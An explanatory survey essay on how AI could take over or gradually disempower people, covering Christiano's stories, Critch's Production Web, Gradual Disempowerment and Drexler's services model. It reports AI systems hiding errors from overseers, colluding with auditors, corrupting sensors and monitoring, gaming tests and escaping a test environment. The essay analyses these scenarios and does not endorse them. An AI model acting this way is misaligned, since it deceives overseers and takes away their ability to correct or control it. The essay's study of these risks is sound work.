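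Training can have the same effect on a single system. In his talk, Christiano considered an AI that disables a server so that people can't see its errors. If they find out and give it a low score, it may learn not to disable servers, or it may learn to make sure that nobody finds out and gives it a low score. Either lesson would prevent a repeat of the incident, and he didn't know which one training would teach.

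Christiano thought small failures could be a great source of evidence if people left them in view and studied them. He worried most that developers would instead train each one away, and that systems would conclude that if they were going to do something bad, it had to be big. He would have been surprised to see AI take over a whole country before it took over the world. Such a takeover would be an almost unmistakable warning, but developers might still be tempted to use it as one more training example of what not to do. He expected researchers to demonstrate the danger fairly convincingly in the laboratory if it was real, though people would need some imagination to connect these demonstrations with the outside world.

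EleutherAI's model is slightly more encouraging. Observed misbehavior usually rises with actual misbehavior, because uncooperative systems weaken the monitoring but don't shut it down completely. Many of the bad runs look bad from the outside. Yet for every run that ends well, another looks almost the same and ends badly. The value of a warning also depends on how fast AI develops. Clarke suggests that if AI develops too quickly, the first warning shot may already be fatal, and if it develops too slowly, people may ignore the warnings, as they have with climate change.

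### An order that nobody carries out

Christiano's example of military leaders whose automated forces ignore an order is a version of the breakdown story without any visible catastrophe. The leaders realize their position all at once, but the date is little evidence of when they lost control, because the army might have been ready to ignore that order for years. A government that gave only orders its AI systems were willing to follow would still think it was in charge. It could learn more by occasionally giving an order that goes against an influence-seeking system's goals, such as to shut down a data center, while it still had people who could do the job by hand, although a patient system might obey that order too.

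### When the systems control the evidence

In 2021, Christiano published another story, which falls between the other two. Each of its AI systems tries to produce results that people will approve of in hindsight, and none secretly pursues a goal unrelated to its work. People handle problems more competently than Christiano actually expected, but they still lose control.

The early incidents are recoverable. An AI financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors who value its output, and they report an excellent quarter with no real revenue. In a war game, drones corrupt a city's communications so that everything looks fine, then let the enemy take the city.

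People fix these problems without much difficulty. Developers penalize the adviser heavily if anyone later discovers a fraud, and they use the corrected accounts to train the factory's system. Generals check on the city by satellite. Later, people audit the auditors and watch each camera with a hundred others. When criminals begin to use untraceable drones, new rules make attacks easier to attribute, and cities become safe again.

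All these repairs teach the systems to avoid anything that people would later discover and dislike, which is nearly the same as avoiding harm as long as people can discover the harm. But before long, AI systems are designing the sensors and robots are building them. Most factories make parts for other factories, and to find out whether a plant produces widgets or weapons, people have to ask another AI that was also rewarded in training for an absence of trouble. They train watchdogs to look for danger, but these can always find something frightening, so people stop listening.

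Eventually the systems break the machinery for detecting problems, and no report shows it. They put flaws into the sensors, seize the data centers and replace the records with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

One reader asked why no AI would expose the plan, since people would surely reward it for doing so. The systems aren't all on the same side, and they constantly compete in ordinary ways, such as marketing for rival burger chains. Christiano answered that some systems would be trained to explain risks, so the plan would have to consist of steps that didn't look clearly bad to people even after someone had pointed out every catch. He considered this one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions. He also said that every machine in the story is misaligned, and that they don't fail merely because of how they interact. He and Critch differ in emphasis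 on this question.

The decisive moment comes before the systems take over the sensors. For some time, people feel as if they are on a train going too fast to jump off, but they still understand enough to shut everything down. A country that did so alone would give up its military strength, so America and China would have to stop together. Christiano thought such an agreement was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid this failure.

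He gives no date for what follows, but the decisive moment most likely comes around the time when people can no longer tell a real warning from a false one. Until then, a watchdog can explain why a particular shipment is dangerous, and people act on it. After that, an accurate warning makes no difference, and the systems could probably corrupt the sensors whenever this became the best way to get good reports. There may never be an attack that most people would recognize, because the screens keep showing that all is well. The end doesn't surprise the experts, who have long known that they couldn't check the reports.

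Christiano placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for how hard alignment is, how well society copes, and how bad the result is. He expected failure to come somewhat earlier if the systems had hidden goals of their own, because they would only need to prevent people from taking back control, rather than falsify everything people see.

### The same problems inside one laboratory

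Christiano guessed that getting from a slightly strange world to the end of the 2021 story would take between three and thirty years, and he set the story near the fast end of that range. He thought a faster takeoff would be much more frightening, and a slower one considerably less so because people would have longer to solve the problem.

With a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside a single AI lab, which Christiano concedes is closer to the stereotype he was criticizing. The lab's managers could no longer follow the research, so they would reward work that looked good, and AI systems would inspect other AI systems. Those systems may also be copies of a single model, so their failures would be correlated from the start. Whether the lab could recover from a correlated failure would depend on how much its remaining staff could do without AI, and they might lose that ability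 long before heavy industry was automated. Christiano's more recent remark that AI could take over within six to twelve months fits this version better than one in which AI first comes to run the world's factories and armies.

The measurement story has already begun on this scale. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, training on the test data, or playing down problems in their work. Redwood's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* puts most of the blame on how developers grade tasks that are hard to check, and finds that efforts to give the systems a better character haven't solved the problem. This is good evidence for Christiano's claim that training favors whatever people can measure, but much weaker evidence for the breakdown story,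 because the behavior is still somewhat incoherent and a system can pursue high scores without planning to gain influence.

Moving the story into a lab also changes who sees the warnings. If an automated company steals its investors' money, the investors complain, and newspapers and regulators hear about it. But the only people who know that a model cheated on an internal research task may be employees of the company training it, who usually respond by training the behavior away.

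## Competitive processes in which no one defects

Both of Christiano's stories depend on misaligned AI systems. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wanted to describe a catastrophe that no particular system, company or person causes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he starts with the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If someone gets distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front picks the route, but it hardly matters who that is, and the leaders may drop to the back several times on the way.

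Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that recovers from interference and whose steps get done no matter who does them. If friends are going to a restaurant together, for example, changing the whole group's mind may be easier than persuading one of them not to go. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not remove these dangers, and might even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies work under.

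### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that can do nearly all of a manager's job, even settling disputes between staff. Businesses that use it make deals faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated businesses begin to trade materials, property, construction and utilities with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Soon this "production web" can run without outside input. One company adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrading the original version. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous payoffs.

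People are better off for a while, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

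In the second version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, some banks keep the companies' business by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the spending is for. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance.

All three versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. The order in which jobs are automated doesn't change the outcome, since each job must eventually pass to something faster than a person. If managers keep their jobs a few years longer, engineers are replaced first. Banks can keep up only by becoming as automated as their customers.

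One reader objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change, when large companies can be inefficient for a long time and customers may revolt. Inefficiency and customer revolts would slow the process, but they would stop it only if customers or their governments stayed willing to pay for the slower companies.

A shorter story of Critch's is about military deterrence rather than production. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each promises to annihilate the other if attacked. A detector malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one variant the systems retaliate automatically, and in another they misinform people instructed to retaliate. Better detectors would make this less likely in both variants, and so would a way of keeping the peace that didn't rely on such threats.

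### The Flash Economy

Critch also tells a much faster version of the Production Web. A company launches a digital currency and promotes it by giving away software that can negotiate deals. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that do business on their own behalf. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some of them run anonymous news sites that leak true information at convenient moments.

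In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys real estate companies and starts building free houses. By the end of month twelve it is building 100,000 a day. Many homeowners, who might object to falling house prices, get free cars and yachts. Some officials are worried, but the DAOs seem to be doing so much good that governments are slow to organize against them.

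Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal in which every nuclear power gives up its weapons, and armed drones are sent to pressure some of the leaders to agree. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with self-replicating factories. Each factory builds five more a day until it runs out of materials. If none ran out, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week. To avoid conflict, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own in case the others attack.

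These fortifications are meant to keep out other DAOs, but they also keep out people. This can happen without any DAO being hostile to humanity, as long as the DAOs are wary of each other.

Sending an armed drone to threaten a head of state is a defection by any reasonable standard, so the Flash Economy is a weaker example of Critch's idea than the slower versions, where the companies do nothing so blatant. The Flash Economy may also have an ordinary decisive moment, when the nuclear weapons are gone and people have lost perhaps their best means of destroying the factories.

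### Too late to stop, with nobody to blame

People in the Production Web eventually "realize with collective certainty" that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can stop the companies. In the third version, some people ask for a shutdown earlier, but governments don't attempt it because they find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive.

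The point of no return therefore comes before people are certain, and it can pass without any company disobeying an order. Suppose a country could get by on 60% of the food it eats now. The web supplies 10% of its food in year one, and this share grows by ten percentage points a year. After a shutdown, the country's own farms could expand by ten points a year, and its stores could cover a total shortfall of 30 points. In year six, the farms supply 40%, so a shutdown would leave the country 20 points short that year and 10 points short the next, which would use up the stores. In year seven, the shortfalls would be 30, 20 and 10 points, twice what the stores hold. Year six is therefore the last year in which the country could get through a sudden shutdown, even if every company would obey at once.

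The country could still withdraw slowly, taking back ten percentage points a year as its farms grew. The loss is permanent only if something prevents this too. The companies might own the farmland and refuse to give it up, which would be a defection. But the land might also be ruined, or the country might fear that a rival would overtake it while it withdrew. In either of these last two cases, people would lose control without any defection.

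*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar two-part test. People are permanently disempowered, even if they are numerous and prosperous, when they have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. By this test, the people who first ask for a shutdown in Critch's third version aren't yet permanently disempowered if a slow withdrawal would still work.

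People could easily miss the deadline, because in year six food is cheaper than ever and every company is behaving well. As in the example of the island with two weeks of food, they would learn more from checking their supplies than from watching the machines.

### Would a loyal company let its owners starve?

In the comments on Critch's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy and then Christiano objected that the companies in the story must be misaligned in the usual sense. Christiano agreed that competition would push companies to automate and to produce as efficiently as possible. But a company loyal to its shareholders would do this to benefit them, and he asked what happens to that goal. If the shareholders ran short of food, a company that could build factories anywhere could put the same effort into growing some. He also asked why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't explain to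 the board what was coming.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, frequent check-ins with the board at first keep the automated chief executive's decisions close to what the board wants, but they also slow the company down. The board tells it to check in less, even if it warns that its decisions will then suit them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. By the time a conversation about the future is urgent, the chief executive is moving too fast to have it.

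He added that treating a number close to 1 as if it were 1 is dangerous, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is fair if small errors compound over a million decisions, but it matters less if the owners can notice and correct errors, which was the purpose of the check-ins.

Christiano replied that a system is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner wants. If it takes your property and doesn't return it when you ask, it is misaligned, even if daily supervision would have prevented this.

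Suppose a hungry shareholder asks for her money. If the company refuses, it has defected, and the scenario depends on an ordinary alignment failure. If it pays, she can buy food, as long as somebody still grows it. Christiano's objection therefore shows that competition alone can't explain why the owners starve. Critch's scenario requires that the shareholders don't ask in time, perhaps because each fears that withdrawing money would let a competitor win. His reply does show how people could get into that position through decisions that each seemed sensible. Better alignment methods might not save them, because the boards could have had a more loyal system and chose a faster one.

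They also disagreed about how much loyalty costs. Christiano thought it costs very little. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of her income, and another reinvests only 95% and consumes the rest, the second owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is only about a third.

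Critch accepted that supporting people is cheap in the long run, but he expected ruthless companies to gain an early lead. He thought these companies might cooperate better because agreeing to increase production is easier than agreeing on what makes a good human life. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese ones would lose money, and competition would eliminate it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two companies loyal to their shareholders could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why companies disloyal to theirs would win.

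Carl Shulman thought governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly 40% of the world economy, and AI and computing are even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries over threats much smaller than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn in time that they were about to die. He conceded that America and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that a small country or company might catch up with them before they could block it. Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI system or project at no more than about 3%.

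Another participant suggested that the dispute might depend on how hard the check-ins are. If one team can realign an automated company in a couple of days, the company was only slightly misaligned, and an agreement to keep doing check-ins might be enough. If each check-in takes a significant share of the human time and effort that went into training the system, the system is badly misaligned, and the real problem is technical. The second case becomes more likely as the companies' work gets harder to follow.

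### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument beyond companies. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because people can vote or take their money elsewhere, and partly because the institutions need people to function. AI may weaken both kinds of influence, but the second could disappear without anyone changing a law.

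People earn wages and spend them, so companies make what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and companies have more reason to serve whoever still has money, which may increasingly mean automated businesses. People could keep getting richer for a time while their share of economic power fell, but later they might be unable to afford what they need.

Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on. An idea that ruined everyone who believed it tended to die out with them, or at least to leave them too poor to spread it. If AI systems write most of what people read and also talk to each other, an idea can spread widely even if its human followers do badly.

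Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and often listen to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies could be in the same position, and with automated police it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Politicians might formally keep their powers but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

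When one institution fails people, they usually turn to another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for higher taxes on the companies that replaced them. But wealthy companies influence elections, and culture influences what voters ask for, so the economy, the state and culture may all fail together. Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) that people often examine one part of this argument and assume another part of society will take care of the problem. He also thinks they are too quick to treat the argument as a familiar story about AI, or to leave the problem to future aligned AI systems.

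The process could begin while people still do the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a newspaper's editors let an assistant choose which stories matter, and its choices differ from those they would make on reflection. If the newspaper is cheaper to produce and outsells its rivals, the assistant's judgment spreads, even though every editor still has a job.

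### What to measure

Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds are, but they propose indicators to track. In the economy, they would measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labor and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. In culture, they would track how much popular content AI creates and how many people form close relationships with AI systems. In politics, they would track the role of AI in the courts and security services, and the complexity of legislation, since people can't control laws they can't understand.

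Most of these indicators could rise while people were doing well. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this criticism, using programmers as an example. If they all use AI to write their code, they may have lost control of it, or they may simply be getting more done. The paper suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with the people using the AI. A direct test would be whether the programmers can still reject the AI's work and get something different.

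RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* is closer to such a test. It concerns decisive coalitions, the groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree. In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything, and RAND proposes measuring how far society is from that point. It also recommends testing whether AI systems reduce the number of people in these coalitions or control which options reach them. A country's AI systems could pass every test of whether they obey orders while the number of people giving them orders fell from thousands to a handful.

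### Would some people keep control?

The most common objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that a handful of people would remain in charge. In the online discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that the problem wouldn't be existential if developers could cheaply align each AI system with the person it works for. In his view, shareholders and politicians want to keep their power and would ask their AI systems whether a new arrangement threatened it. Self-interest would lead at least some of them to keep control, even if they didn't cooperate. Greenblatt did worry that a few people would use AI to seize power from everyone else.

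Kulveit replied that AI systems mostly work for institutions, and that even prime ministers and chief executives partly serve the institutions they lead. In his imagined example, someone asks a government AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI politely confirms the danger and says the remedy is a massive reform of government, but explains that it isn't allowed to help with that and offers mental health advice instead. This is a good reply on behalf of ordinary citizens, but it is less convincing for a president who can order a different AI.

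David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, accepted that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection which the paper didn't directly address. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he said that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems, though he wasn't certain. His example was several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they can't take back. Duvenaud thinks the answer depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which nobody knows yet.

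Tom Davidson, who wrote the forecasting report behind Alexander's stories, gave a longer reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He points out that if AI systems do all the work but own nothing, all income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems do earn money, governments can tax it. Davidson agrees that most citizens might lose their influence, but he can't see how the presidents of America and China and the heads of the AI companies would lose theirs. Truthful AI advisers could warn these few dozen people and help them reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

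Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although the King now has little say in how it is used. Another participant objected that British kings hadn't lost their power gradually. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining power more peacefully, with the French Revolution as a warning. If AI takeovers followed this pattern, AI systems would overthrow some governments by force before others gave way peacefully. The history supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it is poor evidence that this can happen without violence.

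One participant in the earlier discussion had asked for a concrete story in which everyone loses out, and wanted to know why, if people are starving while machines build gold statues, no politician wins an election by promising to stop it. Davidson tried to supply such a story. In it, about twenty companies compete to sell AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, and many come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future. A minority sees what is happening, but others treat its warnings as insults. Eventually people must use AI systems that devote more than 99% of the resources they handle to their own worthless projects.

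Davidson found this more coherent than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale. One difficulty is that the AI systems have to stay moderately misaligned for years. Aligned systems could help researchers improve alignment, while badly misaligned ones would probably sabotage the research, making the danger an ordinary takeover. He also found it harder to believe that people would let things go so far that everyone died. In his version, people mostly live comfortably but lose the rest of the universe.

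Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out too much of how people behave. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that holds them back. In that scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička counters that people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight over it, often before a technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social break caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, and thinks some of the most consequential disruptions may come from this expectation as well as from the AI itself.

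This is a serious problem for any scenario in which nobody notices, but a less serious one for the third version of the Production Web, where people demand a shutdown and governments decide it would cost too much. Opposition could stop the process if it came early enough. In the food example, a campaign that succeeded in year five could close the companies without a famine, but one that succeeded in year eight would have to settle for a slow withdrawal.

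## AI as bounded services or ordinary technology

Nobody in the Production Web scenario plans a takeover, but people still permanently lose power. In two other scenarios, people keep that power. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes very high ability spread across many AI systems that each do a limited job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to keep control of it. Drexler's scenario could hold even if AI progresses very fast, while theirs depends on slow change.

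Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls his model comprehensive AI services. The online forum LessWrong defines a service as a system that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. In one of Drexler's examples, a translation system might draw on more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, but only to turn one text into another, and then it is finished. Together, the services could do anything that a single general AI could, including developing new services. In his talk *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler called the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". It is therefore both a forecast and advice, and the advice could be good even if developers don't follow it.

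### A power station in separate pieces

Drexler describes how services could divide up the work of engineering design. Suppose, for example, that a coastal city needs a 500-megawatt power station. One service talks with officials and writes a plain description of what they want. A second turns the description into specifications for output, noise, cooling water and cost. A third produces thousands of candidate designs, a fourth simulates them, and a fifth scores the results. Other services look for flaws, such as backup generators that a flood could disable. The officials choose from five designs with different costs and risks. Separate services then order the parts and direct the construction robots, and one that had no part in the design inspects the welds.

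Building the station took extraordinary skill, but no system had the goal of getting it built. The design service's task ends when it hands over its designs, so it has no reason to resist if the officials cancel the project the next day. A single AI with the goal of supplying the city with power by 2035 would have a reason to prevent the cancellation, and perhaps to gain influence over the city council beforehand.

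The services still improve. They store good designs in a shared library, and developers upgrade the services using experience from finished power stations. But the design service doesn't upgrade itself, and its task doesn't reward it for trying.

### Research without a self-improving AI

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 and passes its plan on to it. Drexler thinks AI research could speed up enormously without giving any system a chance to do this. Research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. As services take over these tasks, each improvement helps produce the next, but the technology improves as a whole rather than through one system improving itself.

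Drexler warns that accidents, crime and economic disruption from AI may arrive sooner than people expect. He doesn't think people would have to give up control to keep pace with AI research, because they can set its goals, judge its results and monitor it without taking part in every step. Work on basic algorithms could run at full speed because it doesn't directly affect the outside world, while products that do would get closer supervision.

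This separation wouldn't have stopped Agent-4, which plotted inside the research program. The separation protects people only if the research services have no plans of their own.

### What has to hold

Drexler's world avoids a dangerous decisive moment only if no service has long-range goals, services can't act together against the people they work for, and defenders have abilities comparable to those of any attacking AI. Without long-range goals, services have no motive for a takeover, and the other two conditions deny them the opportunity. If only the first condition holds, the decisive moment still comes, but no service takes advantage of it.

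Drexler's case for the first condition starts from Bostrom's idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Bostrom used it to warn that a highly intelligent AI might have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that its goal could equally be to translate one page. Bostrom's argument that a wide range of goals would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources applies to goals about the future. If a system has ten minutes to translate a page, gathering resources wastes time, and developers who train for speed will tend to train that behavior out.

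Drexler concedes that the services as a whole may drift toward self-preservation, because software that people find useful tends to survive, whatever its goals. He calls such tendencies tropisms, like plants' growth toward light, and denies that they amount to a will. But this process resembles the selection in Christiano's breakdown story, where systems that seem helpful gain influence, and Drexler himself wants more research on how services might come to behave like agents when they interact.

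On the second condition, he argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that share a history and can observe each other's actions. It is much harder among many different systems that each make one decision, keep no memory and can't tell what information the others have. He thinks good engineering favors using many different systems anyway, because people get better answers from several competing proposals and a varied group of critics, any one of which could expose collusion.

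Like other layered safeguards, the critics help only to the extent that they fail independently, and ten copies of one model might not. But independence also makes false alarms more common. If ten independent critics each wrongly object to 5% of sound power station designs, about 40% of those designs will draw at least one objection. People then have to work out which objections are valid, which they become unable to do in Christiano's 2021 story.

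The third condition depends on the difference between great ability and a great advantage. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if its owner has far more of it than the rest of civilization combined. An AI that could break into any computer in today's world would have no such advantage in a world whose security services were just as good. Drexler expects strong services to come before dangerous agents, which would give people time to prepare. They could simulate contests between attackers and defenders, give the attackers an edge, and install the defenses that still win. They would also have to monitor the physical resources that untrusted parties controlled. He thinks people could then live alongside superintelligent agents that didn't share their values.

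He admits that this is only a sketch, that it raises hard political questions, and that fast progress with private tools could put one group far enough ahead of the rest to undermine the defense. A participant in an online discussion of Drexler's model argued that a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be can't learn much from past examples, because the technology is new. The service would have to reason well about almost anything, and by the time AI could do that, it might already have produced many dangerous inventions.

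### Advice that doesn't push

Drexler expects leaders to let AI make split-second decisions, such as when to fire a defensive missile, but to keep strategic decisions for themselves. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and choosing among them needn't take long. American nuclear strategy allows for a very swift response, but the strategy itself took decades to work out.

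Whoever writes the menu a leader chooses from may still control the leader, as Agent-5 controls its clients. Drexler proposes optimizing advice for how well it would turn out *if* the client followed it. Suppose a plan is worth 10, and a minister has a 40% chance of adopting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after a misleading one. An adviser trained on actual results has an expected score of 4 for honesty and 9 for deception. An adviser trained on results given adoption has an expected score of 10 either way, so misleading her doesn't raise its score.

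This works only if the developers can measure how good the plan would be, and if ministers choose advisers trained in this way. Drexler is pessimistic about the second condition because he expects competition to favor systems that tell people what appeals to them, as it already does with news.

### Strong pieces or weak pieces

Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that services would replace people in most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. His main objection is that it is hard to be sure a powerful service is safe on its own, and hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

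Some work is hard to divide into separate tasks because the parts depend on one another. An engineer who moves a turbine hall to higher ground, for example, has to remember that the neighbors complained about noise and that the cooling pipes are already at their maximum length. Ngo found the same when writing his critique of Drexler, because he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He expects a system that learns its own way of dividing up a task to beat one whose divisions people can understand. If people can't tell what each part is for, he sees little point in calling the parts services, because each lobe of the brain would then count as a service too.

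Drexler argues that human organizations already divide engineering work in much the way he describes, and that hiding the subtasks inside one system doesn't eliminate them. But something still has to combine the services. Over the years it takes to build a power station, this overseer must notice delays, reassign work and change the plan when a supplier goes bankrupt. Ngo worries that it would need broad knowledge, long-range planning and control over the other services, which are also what it would need to pursue its own goals. He guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with an undivided one, which is an empirical question.

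Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep her. The combined system might then get an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

Ngo argues that somebody will eventually build unified agents, and that they will overtake the services because they try harder to improve themselves. Drexler agrees that such agents will probably come unless people actively prevent them, and he writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. But he argues that they would arrive in a world already full of equally intelligent defenses, so this part of the dispute is about the third condition.

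### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more general argument against relying on AI that only gives information and leaves the acting to people. Gwern points out that an agent can do anything such a tool can, because it can always choose to only answer questions. An agent can also learn better by acting, since it can pick the most useful data to study or spend longer on a hard problem. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the records didn't contain.

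Gwern's other argument is that people slow systems down. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving everything else can never make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess competitions for teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes.

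The argument from learning weakens Drexler's case less than it first seems to. He allows services to act, as driverless cars do, but rules out open-ended goals. A translation system that chooses its own training data is an agent in Gwern's sense, but its task is still limited. Defenders of the services model add that separate services could make the improvements that Gwern expects agents to make to themselves. Another reply is that modern models get most of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed body of data, so the part that acts could be a fairly small addition.

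The argument from speed is harder to answer. Drexler argues that strategic decisions are rare enough for people to make them without slowing anything down. If a company's board takes one day to choose a plan that takes 99 days to carry out, the board accounts for only 1% of the time. But if AI cuts those 99 days to one, the board accounts for half, which puts it in the same position as the human trader even though it hasn't become any slower. The faster services get, the greater the relative delay from keeping people in charge of strategy.

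Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book. They argue that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that an AI with a limited task may exceed its resource limits, but weaker evidence of long-range goals, because o1 was still trying to complete the test.

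### Electric motors and language models

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea of a fast takeoff. In slides of the same name, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that use it, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption comes next, followed by the slower work of adapting to the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit, and he expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. He compares this to the electrification of factories, where replacing a steam engine with an electric motor didn't help much until owners redesigned their buildings and the work inside them.

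The essay also distinguishes capability from power. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor use this distinction to reject the claim that superintelligent AI would make human labor unnecessary. They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and controlling AI to become a growing share of human work.

If this view is right, a sudden jump in an AI's ability needn't cause a sudden jump in its chance of taking over. Suppose an AI would need to control half of a country's power stations to take over. It controls 5% today, and cautious operators hand over another three percentage points each year. Even if its ability jumps overnight, it will take fifteen years to reach half, and in that time operators can learn from accidents and regulators can stop the handover.

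The AI might not wait for permission, though. It could break into the control systems or persuade the operators to hurry. It might also need far less of the economy than this example assumes. Agent-4 only needs its own company to use it for AI research, and a company can start using a new model that way on the day training ends.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as the statement of a worldview, and they see no use in looking further ahead than its scenario. They don't claim that a decisive moment will never come. One reader objected that if AI can eventually substitute for people in much of what they do, "normal" is the wrong word for it, however long the change takes.

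Narayanan and Kapoor's later work mostly clarifies and extends the argument. In September 2025, they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which addresses common misunderstandings and compares their view with *AI 2027*. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026, for publication in 2027. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists a February 2026 piece with Stephan Rabanser on measuring the gap between what AI systems can do and how reliably they do it.

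Unreliability is a good reason to expect slow adoption, but this obstacle could disappear quickly. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A single release that cut errors to a tenth could therefore make an unusable product useful.

### The conditions in late 2026

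By late 2026, the leading models work as long-running agents, often in large teams, and several companies compete to build them. Developers mostly adapt one general model to many jobs rather than building the specialized systems Drexler had imagined. Four years after his report, Drexler acknowledged that language models made general agents look easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still thought his framework fitted reality quite well, because developers can direct a general model at a narrow task, and because language models had learned a great deal about the world without acting in it.

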